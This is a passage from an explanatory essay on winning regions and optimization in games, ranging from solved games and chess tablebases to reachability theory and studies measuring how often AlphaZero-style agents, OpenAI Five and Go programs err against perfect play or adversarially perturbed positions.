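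The lack of any way back can't be decisive for games, because an agent outside its winning region can't force its way in either, and Flint accepts that every basin has an edge. The remaining issue is the size of the target. We could make it smaller by counting only finished games that the agent has not lost, since most positions in the region are unfinished and lead to such games. But the same change would make the bottle cap an optimizer after all, because if the target were "water inside the bottle at midnight", all the earlier states with water inside would become its basin.

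A better reason for treating them differently is how easily each could leave its set. Water doesn't normally get through a closed cap, but a player holding a draw usually has several legal moves that lose, and stays in the region only by avoiding them. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), if the first player opens in a corner, seven of the second player's eight possible replies lose by force and only the center draws. Strong players can face equally narrow choices. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black had only one drawing move on move 66, a bishop move into the corner of the board. According to Lichess, nobody established this convincingly for about thirty years.

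In Ashby's terms, the bottle cap is like the tortoise, and the player holding a draw is like the fencer. A defender of Flint's definition could object that it deliberately ignores how a system gets its results, so it shouldn't matter whether a set holds because of skilled choices or thick plastic. That is a fair reading, and under it "do not lose" fails. But the bottle cap was excluded to avoid crediting an object with optimization when it merely keeps things where they are. A player that finds the one safe move in eight, against an opponent looking for its next slip, does much more than that. It seems more sensible to accept "do not lose" as a target and add a condition to the definition: a system that only holds a set must do so by choosing among actions, some of which would let it leave the set.

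### Solved games

Researchers call a game solved when they know its value under perfect play. Solutions come in several grades, which differ in the disturbances they cover.

| Solution | What researchers have | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The value of the starting position, perhaps without a strategy | No actual play | Hex |
| Weak | A strategy that secures this value from the start | Anything the opponent does | Checkers, Othello |
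| Semi-strong | Exact values for every position that can arise while at least one side plays perfectly | Anything the opponent does, including errors that the agent can punish | Othello on a 6 × 6 board |
| Strong | Perfect play from every position that legal moves can reach | Errors by both sides | Connect Four |

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. The game can't end in a draw, and the first player can force a win. To see why, suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could put a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so both players would win, which is impossible. The proof places the starting position in the first player's winning region for a board of any size, but it doesn't identify a winning move.

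A weak solution provides the moves that guarantee the perfect-play result from the starting position. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, after a 16-year effort, and found that perfect play is a draw. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports the same result for Othello, in which players flip each other's stones on an 8 × 8 board.

Othello has roughly 10²⁸ possible positions, far too many to list. Takizawa could leave out most of them because a proof that Black can at least draw needs only one good move on each of Black's turns, though it must cover every legal move on White's. With about ten legal moves per turn and 58 turns, there are around 10⁵⁸ possible games, but a proof for one side branches on only half of the turns and follows about 10²⁹ lines of play. Proving that the game is a draw takes two such proofs, one for each player. Many lines pass through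 the same positions, which reduces the work further.

Takizawa predicted the results of positions with 50 empty squares and chose a set of them that would settle the whole game if the predictions were right, then did the same for positions with 36 empty squares. A modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program, solved the 36-square positions on a supercomputer. Where a prediction was wrong, Takizawa chose more positions to solve. The finished player, which never loses from the starting position, looks up stored results while more than 36 squares are empty and uses Edax for the rest of the game.

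If the opponent blunders in a drawn game, a weak solution still guarantees the player at least a draw, but it may not include the moves needed to win. To address this, Takizawa introduced the semi-strong solution in 2024. It assigns an exact value to each position that the opponent can bring about while the agent plays perfectly, so the agent never misses an available win. Takizawa completed a semi-strong solution for 6 × 6 Othello on ordinary research hardware. An attempt just to list the positions needed for a strong solution ran out of storage after more than four trillion.

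Flint lets someone overwrite a variable in a running program. The equivalent in a game would be to interrupt play, set up any legally reachable position, even one that no competent player would have allowed, and ask the agent to continue. Only a strong solution covers all of these positions.

James Allen and Victor Allis solved Connect Four independently in 1988, publishing 15 days apart, and John Tromp later solved it strongly with a database of early positions and a fast search for the rest. In 2025, Böck produced a table of results for all 4.5 trillion positions. His program listed every position by the number of discs on the board, then worked backwards from full boards, handling huge sets of positions at once. This took 47 hours on a single processor core and produced an 89.6-gigabyte file. The first player can force a win from an empty board by starting in the center, but against the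 best defense the winning disc is the 41st of the 42 that fit on the board.

### How much of chess is solved

Chess has strong solutions for its endings, in databases called *endgame tablebases*. The programs that generate them work backwards from checkmates, and any position they can't connect to a forced checkmate is a draw. Since 2018, a complete set has covered the about 424 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns.

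There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ positions with eight pieces, nearly a hundred times as many as with seven. In February 2026, Lichess announced tables for 1.3% of them. These tables cover positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote until there is a capture. The programmers can solve this group without the rest because every legal move either stays within the group or captures something and leads to a seven-piece position they have already solved. About half of the eight-piece endings that occur in real games belong to this group. Lichess says the full set is "not on the horizon". In the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a programmer who has written software for the job does not expect the full set before the end of 2030.

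Nobody has solved chess from its starting position, even ultra-weakly. *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* (Dornbusch, 2026) reports Musk's prediction in September 2026 that chess will be "fully solved one day", on the grounds that nearly all chess moves are stupid. Dornbusch agrees that engines become strong partly by discarding bad moves early, but points out that "solved" has a stricter meaning in game theory. Musk's argument is incomplete under the "some" and "every" rules, because a proof that White can force a result may ignore White's stupid moves but has to answer all of Black's. Most stupid moves can be refuted quickly, but the proof still has to cover them, even if a sensible opponent would never play them.

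### Winning from a drawn position

The starting positions of checkers and Othello are outside both players' winning regions, and most experts expect the same of chess. No policy can force a win from a drawn position, so a player can win from one only if the opponent makes at least one mistake. Haque and colleagues, who compared the moves of the AlphaZero-style program Leela Chess Zero with tablebases, define a mistake as a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. By that definition, a clumsy move that keeps a winning position winning is not a mistake.

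They also infer that the best programs still make mistakes, because games between copies of these programs have varied results. The same reasoning applies to AlphaZero's 1,000 games against Stockfish. If perfect chess is a draw, at least one program made a mistake in each of the 161 games that had a winner. If one color can force a win, at least one program made a mistake in each of the 839 draws. In either case, AlphaZero's wins from the starting position are not evidence that the position was in its winning region. If chess is a draw, the wins show that AlphaZero could reach positions where Stockfish made mistakes.

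The value of a position doesn't help a player choose between drawn positions, because they all have a value of zero. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) tackles this problem for a board game that is a draw under perfect play. In many of its drawn positions, one player can hold the draw easily while the other would lose after one small mistake. An "ultra-strong" solution tries to steer towards positions that are difficult for the opponent, so as to win against someone who makes mistakes. A perfect opponent would draw from any of them, so the benefit of choosing one over another depends entirely on which mistakes the opponent tends to make.

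## What happens to the winning region under chance, hidden information and simultaneous moves?

The backward calculation works for the heap game because the game involves no luck, both players see everything and they take turns. Many games lack at least one of these properties. Backgammon has dice, poker has hidden cards, and in Dota 2 both teams act at once while seeing only part of the map.

### A chance of winning instead of a forced win

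Suppose the agent rolls a die that both players can see. If the number is odd, the agent chooses whether a second roll must be higher or lower than the first. If it is even, the opponent chooses. The agent wins if the second roll meets this condition, so a repeat of the first number never wins.

| First roll | Who picks the test | Chance of passing "higher" | Chance of passing "lower" | Agent's chance if both pick well |
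|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | 5/6 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 2 | Opponent | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | Agent | 3/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| 4 | Opponent | 2/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 5 | Agent | 1/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| 6 | Opponent | 0 | 5/6 | 0 |

The six first rolls are equally likely, so the agent's chance of winning before the game starts is the average of the last column, 5/12. This is the *game value* of the starting position, the highest chance of winning that the agent can guarantee against every opponent. The calculation still works backwards from the finished games, with a win scored as 1 and any other result as 0. The agent picks the largest value available and the opponent the smallest, as before. The only new rule is that before a dice roll, a position's value is the average of the values that can follow, weighted by probability.

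The general definition, which de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, give for a state s and a target set R, is

v(s) = sup over the agent's policies of (inf over the opponent's policies of Pr(the game reaches R from s))

"Sup" and "inf" mean the highest and lowest numbers that the policies can reach or get arbitrarily close to. In a game like chess, with turns and no chance, v is always 0 or 1, and the positions with a value of 1 are the winning region.

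In the dice game, no position before the second roll has a value of 1. The old winning region therefore contains only positions where the agent has already won, although a good agent wins five games in twelve even against a perfect opponent. We could turn the values back into a set by choosing a minimum value, such as 1/2, but the rules of the game don't specify one, and a different minimum could give a different basin.

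Chance also means that an agent can lose ground without making a mistake. In the heap game, a perfect player in its winning region stays there whatever legal move the opponent makes. In the dice game, a first roll of 6 cuts the agent's chance of winning from 5/12 to zero, and the agent can't recover through skill. If both sides play perfectly, the dice raise and lower this chance but don't change it on average. Only mistakes shift the average, as when an opponent picks "higher" after a 2 and raises the agent's chance from 1/6 to 4/6. If a coin picked the test instead of the opponent, the agent's chance at the start would be 13/24, about 54% rather than 42%.

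### Almost certain is not certain

Simultaneous moves can produce fractional values without dice. In a game that de Alfaro and colleagues call left-or-right, one player throws a snowball at one of two windows while the other chooses a window to stand behind. With a single throw, the thrower can guarantee a hit with probability 1/2 by tossing a coin, and no policy guarantees more. With unlimited throws, tossing a coin before each throw guarantees an eventual hit with probability 1, as in the two-lane token game.

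"Eventually, with probability 1" is still weaker than a forced win, since the coin could in principle pick the wrong window forever. A second snowball game has a weaker guarantee again. In hide-or-run, a runner hides behind a small hill and wants to get home dry, and a thrower has one snowball. Each round, the runner hides or runs while the thrower waits or throws, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand:

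- If the runner runs and the thrower waits, the runner gets home.
- If the runner runs and the thrower throws, the runner gets wet and loses.
- If the runner hides and the thrower throws, the snowball is gone and the runner can go home safely.
- If the runner hides and the thrower waits, they play another round.

If the runner runs with a small probability p in each round, the thrower does best to throw immediately, because waiting gives the runner a chance to get home unharmed. That throw hits with probability p, so the runner gets home with probability at least 1 − p. Choosing p = 0.01 guarantees a 99% chance of getting home, and p = 0.001 guarantees 99.9%. But p = 0 guarantees nothing, because if the thrower never throws, the runner stays behind the hill forever.

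The value of the game is 1, but no policy gets the runner home with probability 1. To get home against someone who never throws, the runner must run with positive probability in some round, and a thrower who knows the policy can save the snowball for the first such round.

A runner who knew in advance when the throw would come could be certain of winning by hiding until then, or by running at once if there would be no throw. The runner can therefore be certain of beating any fixed plan, but no single policy is certain to beat them all. This cannot happen in games like chess, where Zermelo's theorem implies that a player who can beat each fixed plan also has one policy that beats them all.

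De Alfaro and colleagues separate three grades of winning, which also differ in how long the player may have to wait.

| Grade | What one policy, or a family of policies, guarantees | Example | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | The player always reaches the target | Heap game | No more rounds than there are states |
| Almost-sure | The player reaches it with probability 1 | Left-or-right | Finite on average, but with no upper limit |
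| Limit-sure | For any shortfall above zero, some policy does better | Hide-or-run | No limit, even on average |

In turn-based games without chance, sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide. With chance added, almost-sure and limit-sure winning still coincide, according to *A survey of stochastic omega regular games*, but sure winning can be harder to achieve. For example, the token that a coin pushes back arrives with probability 1, but not surely, because an endless run of heads would keep it from arriving. With simultaneous moves, all three can differ.

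A computer finds the almost-sure states by elimination. It removes the states where the opponent can trap the game outside the target, then forbids any move by the agent that might lead to them. With fewer moves, the agent may be easier to trap, so the computer repeats the process until nothing changes. In hide-or-run, it removes the state where the runner is wet and therefore forbids running. The runner is then stuck in hiding if the thrower keeps waiting, so the computer removes the hiding state too, leaving only "safe" and "home".

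Whether the hiding place can still belong to a basin depends on how we read "tends" in Flint's definition. A runner with a 99.9% chance surely tends to get home. A deadline seems to matter more in practice than the gap between 99.9% and 100%. If the runner must be home or safe within N rounds, the highest chance any policy can guarantee is N/(N + 1). With one round, the best policy is to run with probability 1/2. With two, it is to run with probability 1/3 in the first round, which guarantees 2/3 whether the thrower throws or waits. Getting to 99% takes 99 rounds. The definition of a basin for this game therefore needs both a probability and a time limit.

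### When won and lost positions look the same

So far, both players have known which state the game is in. With hidden information, they no longer do. For example, in a game with three cards numbered 1, 2 and 3, the agent draws one, the opponent draws another, and the last stays face down. The higher card wins.

An agent holding the 2 has won if the opponent holds the 1 and lost if the opponent holds the 3. The agent can't tell these positions apart, so they belong to the same *information state*, which is defined by everything the agent has observed so far. This information state includes one position inside the winning region and one outside it.

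Counting an information state as won when every position in it is won doesn't repair the definition either. Suppose the agent instead wins by correctly calling whether its own card is the higher or the lower of the two. When it holds the 2, both possible positions are wins for someone who can see the cards, because one of the calls is right in each. But the right call differs between them, and the agent has to treat them alike, so the best chance of winning it can guarantee is 1/2, by tossing a coin. With a 1 or a 3 it always knows the answer, so its chance before the deal is (1 + 1/2 + 1)/3, or 5/6.

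A basin for this agent must therefore consist of information states or of *beliefs*, which assign a probability to each position the agent might be in. If the agent holds the 2 and the opponent holds the 3 with probability q, the better call wins with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. If q is accurate, the agent wins at least 90% of the time when q is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

The rules fix q at the deal, but afterwards it depends on how the opponent behaves. Suppose the opponent says "high" or "low" before the agent's call, honestly or not. An opponent with the 3 always says "high", and one with the 1 says it half the time. On hearing "high", the agent should raise q from 1/2 to 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3, and call its own card lower. If the opponent then switches to saying "high" only with the 1 and "low" only with the 3, an agent that keeps its old beliefs loses every time it holds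 the 2. An agent that tosses a coin instead wins half of those games whatever the opponent does, and the calculated belief improves on that only against opponents who behave roughly as expected.

### Pursuit and the barrier

Some contests run continuously instead of in moves. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed a theory of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He sketched it in a 1951 internal paper, *Games of Pursuit*, but didn't publish it openly until 1965, according to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*.

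A relatively simple case comes from Lee and Bakolas (2021), in *Guarding a Target Set from a Single Attacker in the Euclidean Space*. An attacker tries to enter a target before a faster defender catches it. Both see each other throughout, and the best path for each is a straight line. If the target is a single point, the attacker wins when

attacker's distance from the target < γ × defender's distance from the target

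where γ is the attacker's speed divided by the defender's. For example, let the defender run at one meter per second from ten meters away, and the attacker at half that speed. The attacker can force its way in from anywhere within five meters, and the defender can force a capture if the attacker starts further out. For a larger target, the calculation finds the circle of points that the attacker can reach first, and the attacker wins if the inside of that circle overlaps the target.

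The five-meter circle is what Isaacs called a *barrier*, the surface between the states where capture is unavoidable and the states where a player can escape it. *On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential* explains that a game crosses the barrier only when someone plays badly. An attacker four meters out needs eight seconds and the defender needs ten. The defender can't force the attacker across the barrier, but if the attacker hesitates for more than two seconds while the defender runs in, the attacker ends up on the losing side.

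For more complicated motion, the usual method turns the yes-or-no question of reaching the target into a number. Let l(x) be zero or less inside the target and positive outside it, for instance the distance to the target. Let V(x, t) be the lowest final value of l that the agent can guarantee from state x at time t. At the deadline V equals l, and before it V satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

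∂V/∂t + min over u of (max over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)) = 0

Here f is the velocity of the state when the agent applies control u and the opponent applies d, and ∇V describes how V changes from one state to the next. At every instant, the agent steers to lower V and the opponent steers to raise it. If both do this perfectly, V stays constant along their path. The states with V ≤ 0 form the winning region, and *Construction of the Barrier for Reach-Avoid Differential Games in Three-Dimensional Space* (2019) identifies its edge as Isaacs' barrier. "Min" and "max" replace the "some" and "every" in the rules for board games.

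In a *reach-avoid* problem, the agent must also avoid forbidden states on the way. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games*, ensure this by keeping V at or above a second function, h(x), which is positive in the forbidden states. They applied the method to two aircraft that must fly through wind and each arrive within a window of space and time without colliding.

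The calculation in that example treats the wind as an opponent trying to make the aircraft late. The equation is the same for an enemy as for noise for which engineers know only the bounds. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the disturbance an "instantaneous informational advantage", like the disturber that saw the agent's lane before blocking it. It explains that noise doesn't react to the agent, but that whatever the agent does, one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for it.

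The difference lies outside the winning region, where a competent enemy will stop the agent but noise may let it through nearly every time. If we replace the defender with a boat that drifts at random at up to the same speed, the calculation still gives a circle of five meters, but an attacker starting at six meters would usually get in. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) therefore calls the worst-case guarantee conservative. To calculate how often the agent succeeds against noise, we would need to know the probabilities of the disturbances and average over them, as in the dice game.

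Computers usually solve the equation on a grid, which is practical only for small problems. Two players on a plane have four coordinates in total, so a grid with 100 values per coordinate has 100 million points. Adding a third player raises this to a trillion.

### OpenAI Five's estimates of its own chances

Dota 2 has hidden information, simultaneous moves and chance, such as random variation in attack damage. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values at each step, compared with four coordinates in the pursuit game, so nobody could have computed the game value on a grid. When an enemy character was out of sight, the input repeated what the team had last seen of it. The network's memory also carried information from earlier in the game, so a basin for OpenAI Five would have to contain histories of observations rather than single ones.

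Berner and colleagues did, however, add an output to the network that estimated the probability of winning. They trained it on 30-second segments of self-play games, most of which end long before anyone has won. For a segment running from time t₁ to t₂, the number that the output learned to match was

- y = 1 if the segment ended the game in a win
- y = 0 if the segment ended the game in a loss
- y = ŷ(t₂), the network's own estimate at the end of the segment, otherwise

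The result of a 45-minute game thus travels backwards through about 90 segments, each learning from the next. This resembles the backward calculation for the dice game, but it uses only the games that were actually played and does not search for the agent's best move or the opponent's most damaging reply. The output is trained to estimate roughly how often OpenAI Five wins from similar situations when the other team also plays like OpenAI Five. The game value, by contrast, is a guarantee against every opponent.

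The estimate relies on the same assumption for the hidden part of the map. An observation fits many arrangements of unseen enemies, and the estimate in effect averages over them, weighted by how often each occurred in self-play. A human team that hides its characters in unusual places changes those frequencies, as the opponent who switched signals did in the card game.

The published estimates did favor the eventual winner in three games that an earlier version played in August 2018 against a team of strong human players, four of them former professionals. According to *OpenAI Five Benchmark: Results* (OpenAI, 2018), after the teams had chosen their characters, OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning was 95% in the first game and 76.2% in the second, and it won both. For the third game, the audience deliberately gave it a bad set of characters. The estimate started at 2.9% and rose to 17%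 at one point, but the humans won. Three results are far too few to show whether a 95% estimate comes true 95% of the time. Human observers had thought the first matchup was about even, which could mean that they misjudged the characters or that the estimate overrated how well the humans would play theirs.

In the first game against OG in 2019, the estimate fell at around five minutes, when OpenAI Five lost three characters in quick succession. It reached 95% at around 18 minutes, after OpenAI Five had killed three of OG's. Berner and colleagues also fed this game to successive versions of a second, separately trained agent, and its estimates gradually converged on those of the original. This makes it less likely that the estimates were an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show that they were accurate against humans, because both agents had learned only from self-play.

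The assumption about the opponent is easiest to see in the choice of characters. Berner and colleagues estimated the chance of winning each of the 4,900,896 possible matchups. The program that picked characters assumed that the other team would make the most damaging picks, but the estimates it used came from self-play. When OG picked Riki fourth, the estimate didn't change, although humans and OpenAI Five play that character very differently. OpenAI Five also gave Earthshaker a low value because it had trouble with the geometry of one of that character's abilities. Against a human team that used the ability well, it would probably have overestimated its chances.

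## How closely do trained agents match the true winning region?

In solved games, researchers know the exact winning region and can compare it with a trained agent's *actual basin*, the positions from which that agent wins against a particular opponent. The two can differ when the agent fails to win a position it could have won, or wins a lost position because its opponent makes a mistake. Nobody can check OpenAI Five's estimates this way, because the true game value of Dota 2 is unknown.

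Playing every position to the end would take too long, so most studies check one move at a time. They count mistakes, the moves that give away a win or a draw.

### Chess endings with three to five pieces

In 2021, Haque and colleagues ran this test on the open-source, AlphaZero-style program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0). They covered nine types of ending with three or four pieces and kept every position in which the choice of move affects the result. Lc0 chose one move in each position, and a tablebase showed whether it was a mistake. They tested a weak network, saved after only 60 updates from random play, and a strong one that was the best of its series at the time. Each network played alone and with a search of 400 steps. The table gives the number of mistakes in five of the endings.

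| Ending | Positions | Weak network alone | Weak network, 400 steps | Strong network alone | Strong network, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn v king | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| King and rook v king and rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| King and queen v king and rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| King and pawn v king and rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |
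| King and pawn v king and pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |

With the strong network and 400 steps of search, Lc0 made no mistakes in any three-piece ending. In king and pawn against king and pawn, the strong network alone made a mistake in 0.44% of positions. Search reduced this to about one position in 11,000, and increasing the search to 1,600 steps cut the 423 remaining mistakes to 52.

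These rates are per move, and an agent has to get a whole series of moves right to win. If a win takes 30 moves and mistakes occur at random at these rates, the strong network alone would keep the win about 88% of the time, and with 400 steps of search about 99.7%. Mistakes actually cluster in certain kinds of position, so the actual basin probably has a few large holes rather than many tiny ones. The test also doesn't measure progress, so a program that always kept the win but never got closer to checkmate would get a perfect score.

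The network's mistakes were most common in rare kinds of position. Only 3.5% of positions with a queen against a rook are draws, and the strong network made mistakes in 2% of the draws but only 0.15% of the wins. This fits the idea that a network learns best the positions it trains on most often, though Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebases, not in Lc0's training games. Search fixed most mistakes where the result was only a few moves away, whether or not the position was rare.

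Haque and colleagues also sampled 830,716 five-piece positions with a king, queen and rook against a king and queen. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 1.86% of them, compared with averages of 0.23% for the four-piece endings and 0.009% for the three-piece ones. With 400 steps of search, the five-piece rate was 0.086%. The error rate rises steeply with the number of pieces, but the five-piece figure comes from a single ending, which they picked partly because it contains difficult positions. A long win isn't necessarily difficult to start, since the network chose a correct first move without search in this ending's longest win, which takes 131 moves, counting both sides.

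*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared a later version of Lc0 with Stockfish, which by then also used a neural network. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Lc0 made them in 1.32% and 1.07%, respectively. Search greatly reduced both programs' mistakes in the four sets of positions where the researchers tested it. Strangely, when White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of Stockfish's few mistakes came in positions where White was attacking the pawn, which human players would usually capture.

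Sadmine and colleagues set both programs to a chess rating of 2850, well below Stockfish's full strength. Lc0 made errors in 1.8% of winning positions with a pawn on each side, up from 0.44% in 2021. These error rates therefore apply to a particular network with particular settings, not to Lc0 or Stockfish in general.

### When search makes a good choice worse

In a few positions, the network alone chose a correct move and search replaced it with a mistake. This is surprising because search is meant to correct the network.

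AlphaZero-style search scores each move as Q + U and next explores the move with the highest score. Q is the network's average estimate for the positions searched after that move. U is a bonus that starts larger for moves the network rates as more probable and shrinks as the search visits them, so Q eventually determines the choice. If the network rates the right move as highly probable but underestimates the positions that follow it, the search shifts towards a worse move.

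Haque and colleagues examined a chess position with White's king on a3 and pawn on d2, and Black's king on b1 and pawn on g7. White wins by advancing the pawn two squares, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The network gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability (35.6%) than the king move (34.8%), but it rated the position after the king move higher. Searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 steps all chose the king move. In the winning line, both pawns become queens, and White then wins Black's queen through a series of checks. The search began to reach those positions after about 2,200 steps, and from 2,700 steps it chose the pawn move.

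In one five-piece position, the search preferred a winning move for its first 36 steps, then drawing moves until it had taken about 80,000. Cases like these are rare, and more search reduced the total number of mistakes in every ending where any remained. Still, a position can drop out of a program's actual basin when the program searches for longer, and return when it searches for longer still.

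### Whole games against a perfect opponent

A closer test of the winning region is to have agents play complete games against a solver that never makes a mistake. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, did this from 406 openings in Connect Four and 128 in Hex on a 7 × 7 board. They counted an error whenever an agent got a worse result than the opening's true value. The solver exploits any mistake, so an agent that wins has stayed inside its winning region for the whole game.

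They trained an AlphaZero-style agent and a simpler one that learns the values of positions by looking one move ahead. In Hex, the simpler agent made fewer errors than the AlphaZero-style agent did with any search budget they tried. The AlphaZero-style agent must therefore have lost from some openings it could have won, even though the Hex solver plays arbitrary moves when it is losing, which makes it easier to beat. The Connect Four solver is a tougher opponent because it delays a loss for as long as possible.

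Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, had their AlphaZero-style agent play itself at Connect Four and compared each move with a perfect solver's. The moves matched 78.5% of the time, and all 60 games contained errors. In 56 positions reached by random play, the match rate fell to 59%. Their standard appears stricter than the one in the chess studies, because the solver ranks a quick win above a slow one. Still, the first deviation came at about the second disc on average, and only one opening move keeps the first player's win.

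Their records also show the opposite mismatch, in which the agent wins from positions outside the winning region. According to the solver, the player to move was losing in 814 positions from these games, but that player went on to win 117 times because its opponent, a copy of the same agent, made mistakes. Such wins can harm training because the network is trained on final results and so learns to rate these lost positions as good.

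### Nim and the trouble with parity

Nim has a simple exact solution but is hard for AlphaZero-style agents. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The journal *Machine Learning* published the work in 2026.

To find out who is winning, write each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. The *nim-sum* has a 1 for every column with an odd count and a 0 for every column with an even count. Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

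| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Nim-sum** | **1** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

The player to move loses exactly when every column is even. Any move from such a position changes the digits of one heap and so makes at least one column odd. If some column is odd, there is always a move that makes every column even. The empty board, where the player to move has lost, has only even columns. In the example, the player has to shrink the heap of nine, since no other heap has a 1 in the eights column. Flipping its digits in the three odd columns turns 1001 into 0010, which is two, so the only winning move is to take seven.

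Neural networks have difficulty learning *parity*, which is whether a count is odd or even. Changing any one digit reverses the answer, so someone who sees every digit except one knows no more than someone who sees none. Parity therefore gives a network no partial clue to pick up and gradually improve on, whereas in chess or Go, part of the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead. Self-play makes learning parity even harder, because weak players' mistakes give many positions the wrong label.

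Zhou and Riis measured how often the network was right about who was winning and whether its top move was a winning one.

| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Correct about who is winning | Top move compared with a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | About 90% | Much better |
| The same and 11 | 46,080 | Over 60% | Better, by a smaller margin |
| The same and 11, 13 | 645,120 | About 50%, as good as guessing | Almost the same |

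Even the seven-heap agent's rating rose for much of its training. Zhou and Riis calculated the ratings from games against earlier versions of the same agent, so it could improve on those versions while having learned almost nothing about most positions. Boige and colleagues likewise criticize ratings in general for measuring strength only relative to a particular set of opponents.

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to test whether parity caused the difficulty. They replaced the five-heap agent's network with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for each position, and its choice of moves became about twice as accurate. They also tried a version of Nim in which each player owns certain heaps and can take counters only from those. The best policy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. Both results fit their explanation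 but don't prove it, because the tables were no better than the network at judging who was winning, and the second game lacks parity but is easier than Nim in other ways too. They also tested only one type of network, and they say they aren't trying to prove the task impossible.

### Champions and experts

The five-heap agent plays the standard starting position, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, correctly. Its network gives a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which is to take the whole heap of nine. If the first player instead takes two counters from the heap of seven, the second player faces the position in the table above. There the network gives a probability of 97.4% to taking eight of the nine counters, which loses because the opponent can remove the heap of three and leave two matching pairs. The right move is to take seven, but search doesn't find it either. The published percentages imply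 that search tried this move only about nine times in more than four million steps.

Zhou and Riis call an agent a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, and an *expert* if it finds a best move in every position that legal play can reach. These levels correspond to weak and strong solutions, respectively. A solution comes with a proof, but researchers usually have to judge an agent from a sample of games or positions.

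An agent can be a champion after learning very little. In a game with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the winning first move is to take both counters from the larger heap. After that, every legal move removes a single counter and neither player can make a mistake, so a champion needs to learn only the first move. An expert must also handle positions where the heap of two remains and any number of the single counters are gone, which requires working out whether the number of single counters left is odd or even.

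Kong and colleagues found a similar gap in Chomp, a game played on a grid of squares. A player picks a square and removes it along with everything below and to the right, and whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. On a 10 × 11 board, their ordinary AlphaZero-style agent made the solver's choice less than half the time. Another agent, which they trained with the solver's best moves as extra guidance, made no errors in 60 games against itself but chose wrongly in six of 35 positions from random play. This agent may not even be a champion, because a different opponent might have led it into one of the positions it gets wrong.

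A champion withstands any opponent from the starting position, which is usually what people mean when they praise a game-player's record. Only an expert also withstands someone setting up a different legal position, which is the counterpart of overwriting the guess in Flint's program.

### Extra stones on a Go board

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this second kind of robustness in Go. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that made no real difference, and asked strong programs for their next move. Each added stone had to lie in territory that one player already controlled and barely change the chance of winning, according to a much longer search by KataGo, a leading Go program. The test succeeded if the program's move was good before the change but lowered its chance of winning by at least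 50 percentage points afterwards.

In one example, KataGo was playing Black and could capture a large group of white stones. After Lan and colleagues added two irrelevant stones, it saved four of its own stones instead and let the white group live. The researchers showed a sample of 100 examples to three amateur players, who quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. With the original move as a hint, the players could also confirm all of the bad moves by networks playing alone and 70% of those by programs using search.

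Lan and colleagues found at least one such position in all 19 of the AlphaGo Zero games they tested when KataGo's network ran without search. With 50 search steps, they found one in 13 of the 19 games (68%). Each game offered hundreds of thousands of altered positions to look through, so these rates don't show how often a random extra stone would fool KataGo. More search made the failures harder to find, and 50 steps is a small amount of search.

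Changing the position without involving an opponent makes a failure easier to explain. The same player is still winning and the same move still works, so if the program fails, its choice must have depended on something that should have been irrelevant, rather than on a harder position or a better opponent. Part of the cause was the order of play, because Go networks also receive the most recent moves as input, and the added stones appeared as the latest moves. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's output over two different orders of the same moves, the success rate of attacks that added one stone fell from 84% to 58%.

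The added stones are an adversarial disturbance, because the researchers searched for the ones that would do the most harm. But the disturbance happens only once and the game stops there, so the experiment doesn't show whether the program would go on to lose. Lan and colleagues could not steer a program into these positions during a normal game, though others have since trained opponents to exploit weaknesses in Go programs.

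### From small games to chess, Go and Dota 2

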